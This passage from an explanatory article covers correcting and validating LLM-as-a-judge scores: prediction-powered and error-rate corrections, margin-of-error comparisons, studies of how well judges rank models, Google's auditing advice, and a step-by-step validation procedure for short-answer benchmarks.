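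Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge's grades. For the binary judge, the best λ is about 0.65, which gives 69 + 0.65 × 2 = 70.3%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the plain version has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. For yes/no verdicts, the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

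The next table shows the 95% margin of error for the binary judge, in percentage points, under the variance formulas from both papers. The calculations use 10,000 judged answers, a true accuracy of 70% and a random labelled sample.

| Labelled answers | Human labels alone | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±8.8 | ±7.1 | ±6.3 |
| 200 | ±6.4 | ±6.3 | ±5.1 | ±4.5 |
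| 500 | ±4.0 | ±4.1 | ±3.3 | ±2.9 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±3.0 | ±2.4 | ±2.1 |

Halving a margin takes roughly four times as many labels. The error-rate correction does no better here than using the human labels without the judge's 10,000 verdicts, because the strict error is so high. If both errors were 5%, 200 labels would give ±3.5 points under the error-rate correction and ±3.2 under plain prediction-powered inference. Both margins are about half what the human labels alone would give.

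Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when correcting a judge's scores with their method beats using human labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal and judged answers are unlimited, each rate must be below about 15%. At 5%, the method beats human labels alone for any true accuracy from 6% to 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare open-ended replies, was accurate enough. Short factual answers are easier to grade, so more judges should be accurate enough for them.

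#### Which correction to use

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same mix of answers as the test. Suppose a researcher labels answers from an old QA model that is 50% accurate, and the binary judge scores that model at 41.5%, which is 8.5 points too low. If the judge scores a new model at 57.0%, adding 8.5 points gives 65.5%, but the new model's true accuracy is 70%. The error-rate correction gives 70%, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason.

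That condition did not hold in Fiedler's tests. For comparing QA models, it is safer to label some of each model's answers and apply the tuned prediction-powered method to each model separately, though this requires more labels. Reusing old error rates makes sense for a quick estimate, or after checking that the rates are stable.

### Can a judge rank models despite its mistakes?

As noted earlier, a judge can misgrade many answers and still rank QA models correctly, provided that its mistakes fall evenly across the models.

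*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten language models, each given four kinds of prompt, and eight reward models (models trained to score replies). These judges graded the replies of 63 systems to 500 instructions, and the paper compared the resulting 48 rankings with one based on human votes in Chatbot Arena.

The best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, so it put about 8 or 9 of every 100 pairs of systems in the wrong order. GPT-4o and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters both reached 0.82. Judges that did better on single verdicts in another benchmark were not always better at ranking systems, although the prompts differed between the two tests. The choice of prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

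Many of the judges' errors varied from system to system. Most judges overrated the system Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They underrated an older version of GPT-4, which humans ranked 27th and the judges gave a median rank of 38th. Judges whose bias varied more between systems tended to produce worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56). Gera and colleagues also found that some judges exaggerate differences between systems, turning a human win rate of 80% into more than 90%. This doesn't harm the ranking, but it overstates the size of a lead.

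*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a smaller study with newer judges, found a wider spread. Five judges decided 4,000 comparisons among nine systems, and their agreement with human votes was poor, with a median kappa of 0.217. Even so, two judges each put all but 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the right order. Two others each got 6 pairs wrong, and the last got 15 wrong, not much better than chance. A low kappa is therefore compatible with both good and bad rankings.

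Both studies used open-ended replies without reference answers, which leave more room for judges and people to disagree. Rankings based on short answers should be more reliable, but the judge's mistakes must still be spread evenly across the models being ranked.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that a judge that behaves the same way towards every model will rank them correctly when there are two grades, but may not when there are three or more. Suppose a partly correct answer is worth half a point, and the judge always gives it a full point. A model with 50% correct and 50% wrong answers should score 0.50, and does. One with 90% partly correct and 10% wrong answers should score 0.45 but scores 0.90, so it wrongly ranks above the first.

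### Google's guidance on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published advice for companies that use judges to test their AI systems. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it asks for three things:

- **Stability.** Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the grading instructions are ambiguous.
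- **Agreement with people.** Compare the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, since a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the answers are good.
- **Several judges.** Give each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate judge. Also run at least two different models on the same outputs and look for places where they diverge.

Reporting kappa is sensible because raw agreement overstates how well judges perform. Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench. But kappa doesn't separate strict errors from lenient ones, so it can't correct a benchmark score. For panels of judges, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

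Measuring each judge's errors may help more than adding judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a regression that estimates each judge's two error rates from five human-labelled datasets. The regression cut the largest error in a score to 1.2%, half the largest error from the best combination of 14 models.

### Validating a judge on a new short-answer dataset

Bavaresco (2025) recommends checking a judge against human labels for the particular task before using it. For short answers, the evidence supports this procedure:

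1. Write the grading rules before labelling anything. They should say whether the reference or the facts decide, and how to treat extra detail, missing detail, partial lists and refusals. Give the same rules to the people and the judge.
2. Fix the judge model and the prompt. Grade a few hundred answers twice to measure stability, and submit some empty answers to see whether the judge accepts them.
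3. Draw about 200 questions at random and label every QA model's answer to each. Two people should grade each answer without seeing which model wrote it or what the judge decided, and a third should settle disagreements. Don't pick answers by the judge's verdict unless you weight them afterwards, because this distorts both error rates.
4. For each QA model, publish the four counts of the two-by-two table, together with the strict error, the lenient error and J, with intervals.
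5. Compare the error rates between models. If they differ clearly, or if J is low for any model, don't share one pair of rates.
6. Correct each model's score with its own labels, preferably by the tuned prediction-powered method, and report the raw score beside it. To compare two models, use a cluster bootstrap over questions.
7. If the interval for the difference includes zero, label more answers or report that the models are too close to separate.
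8. Label a new sample whenever the judge, the prompt or the dataset changes, and for each QA model added later.
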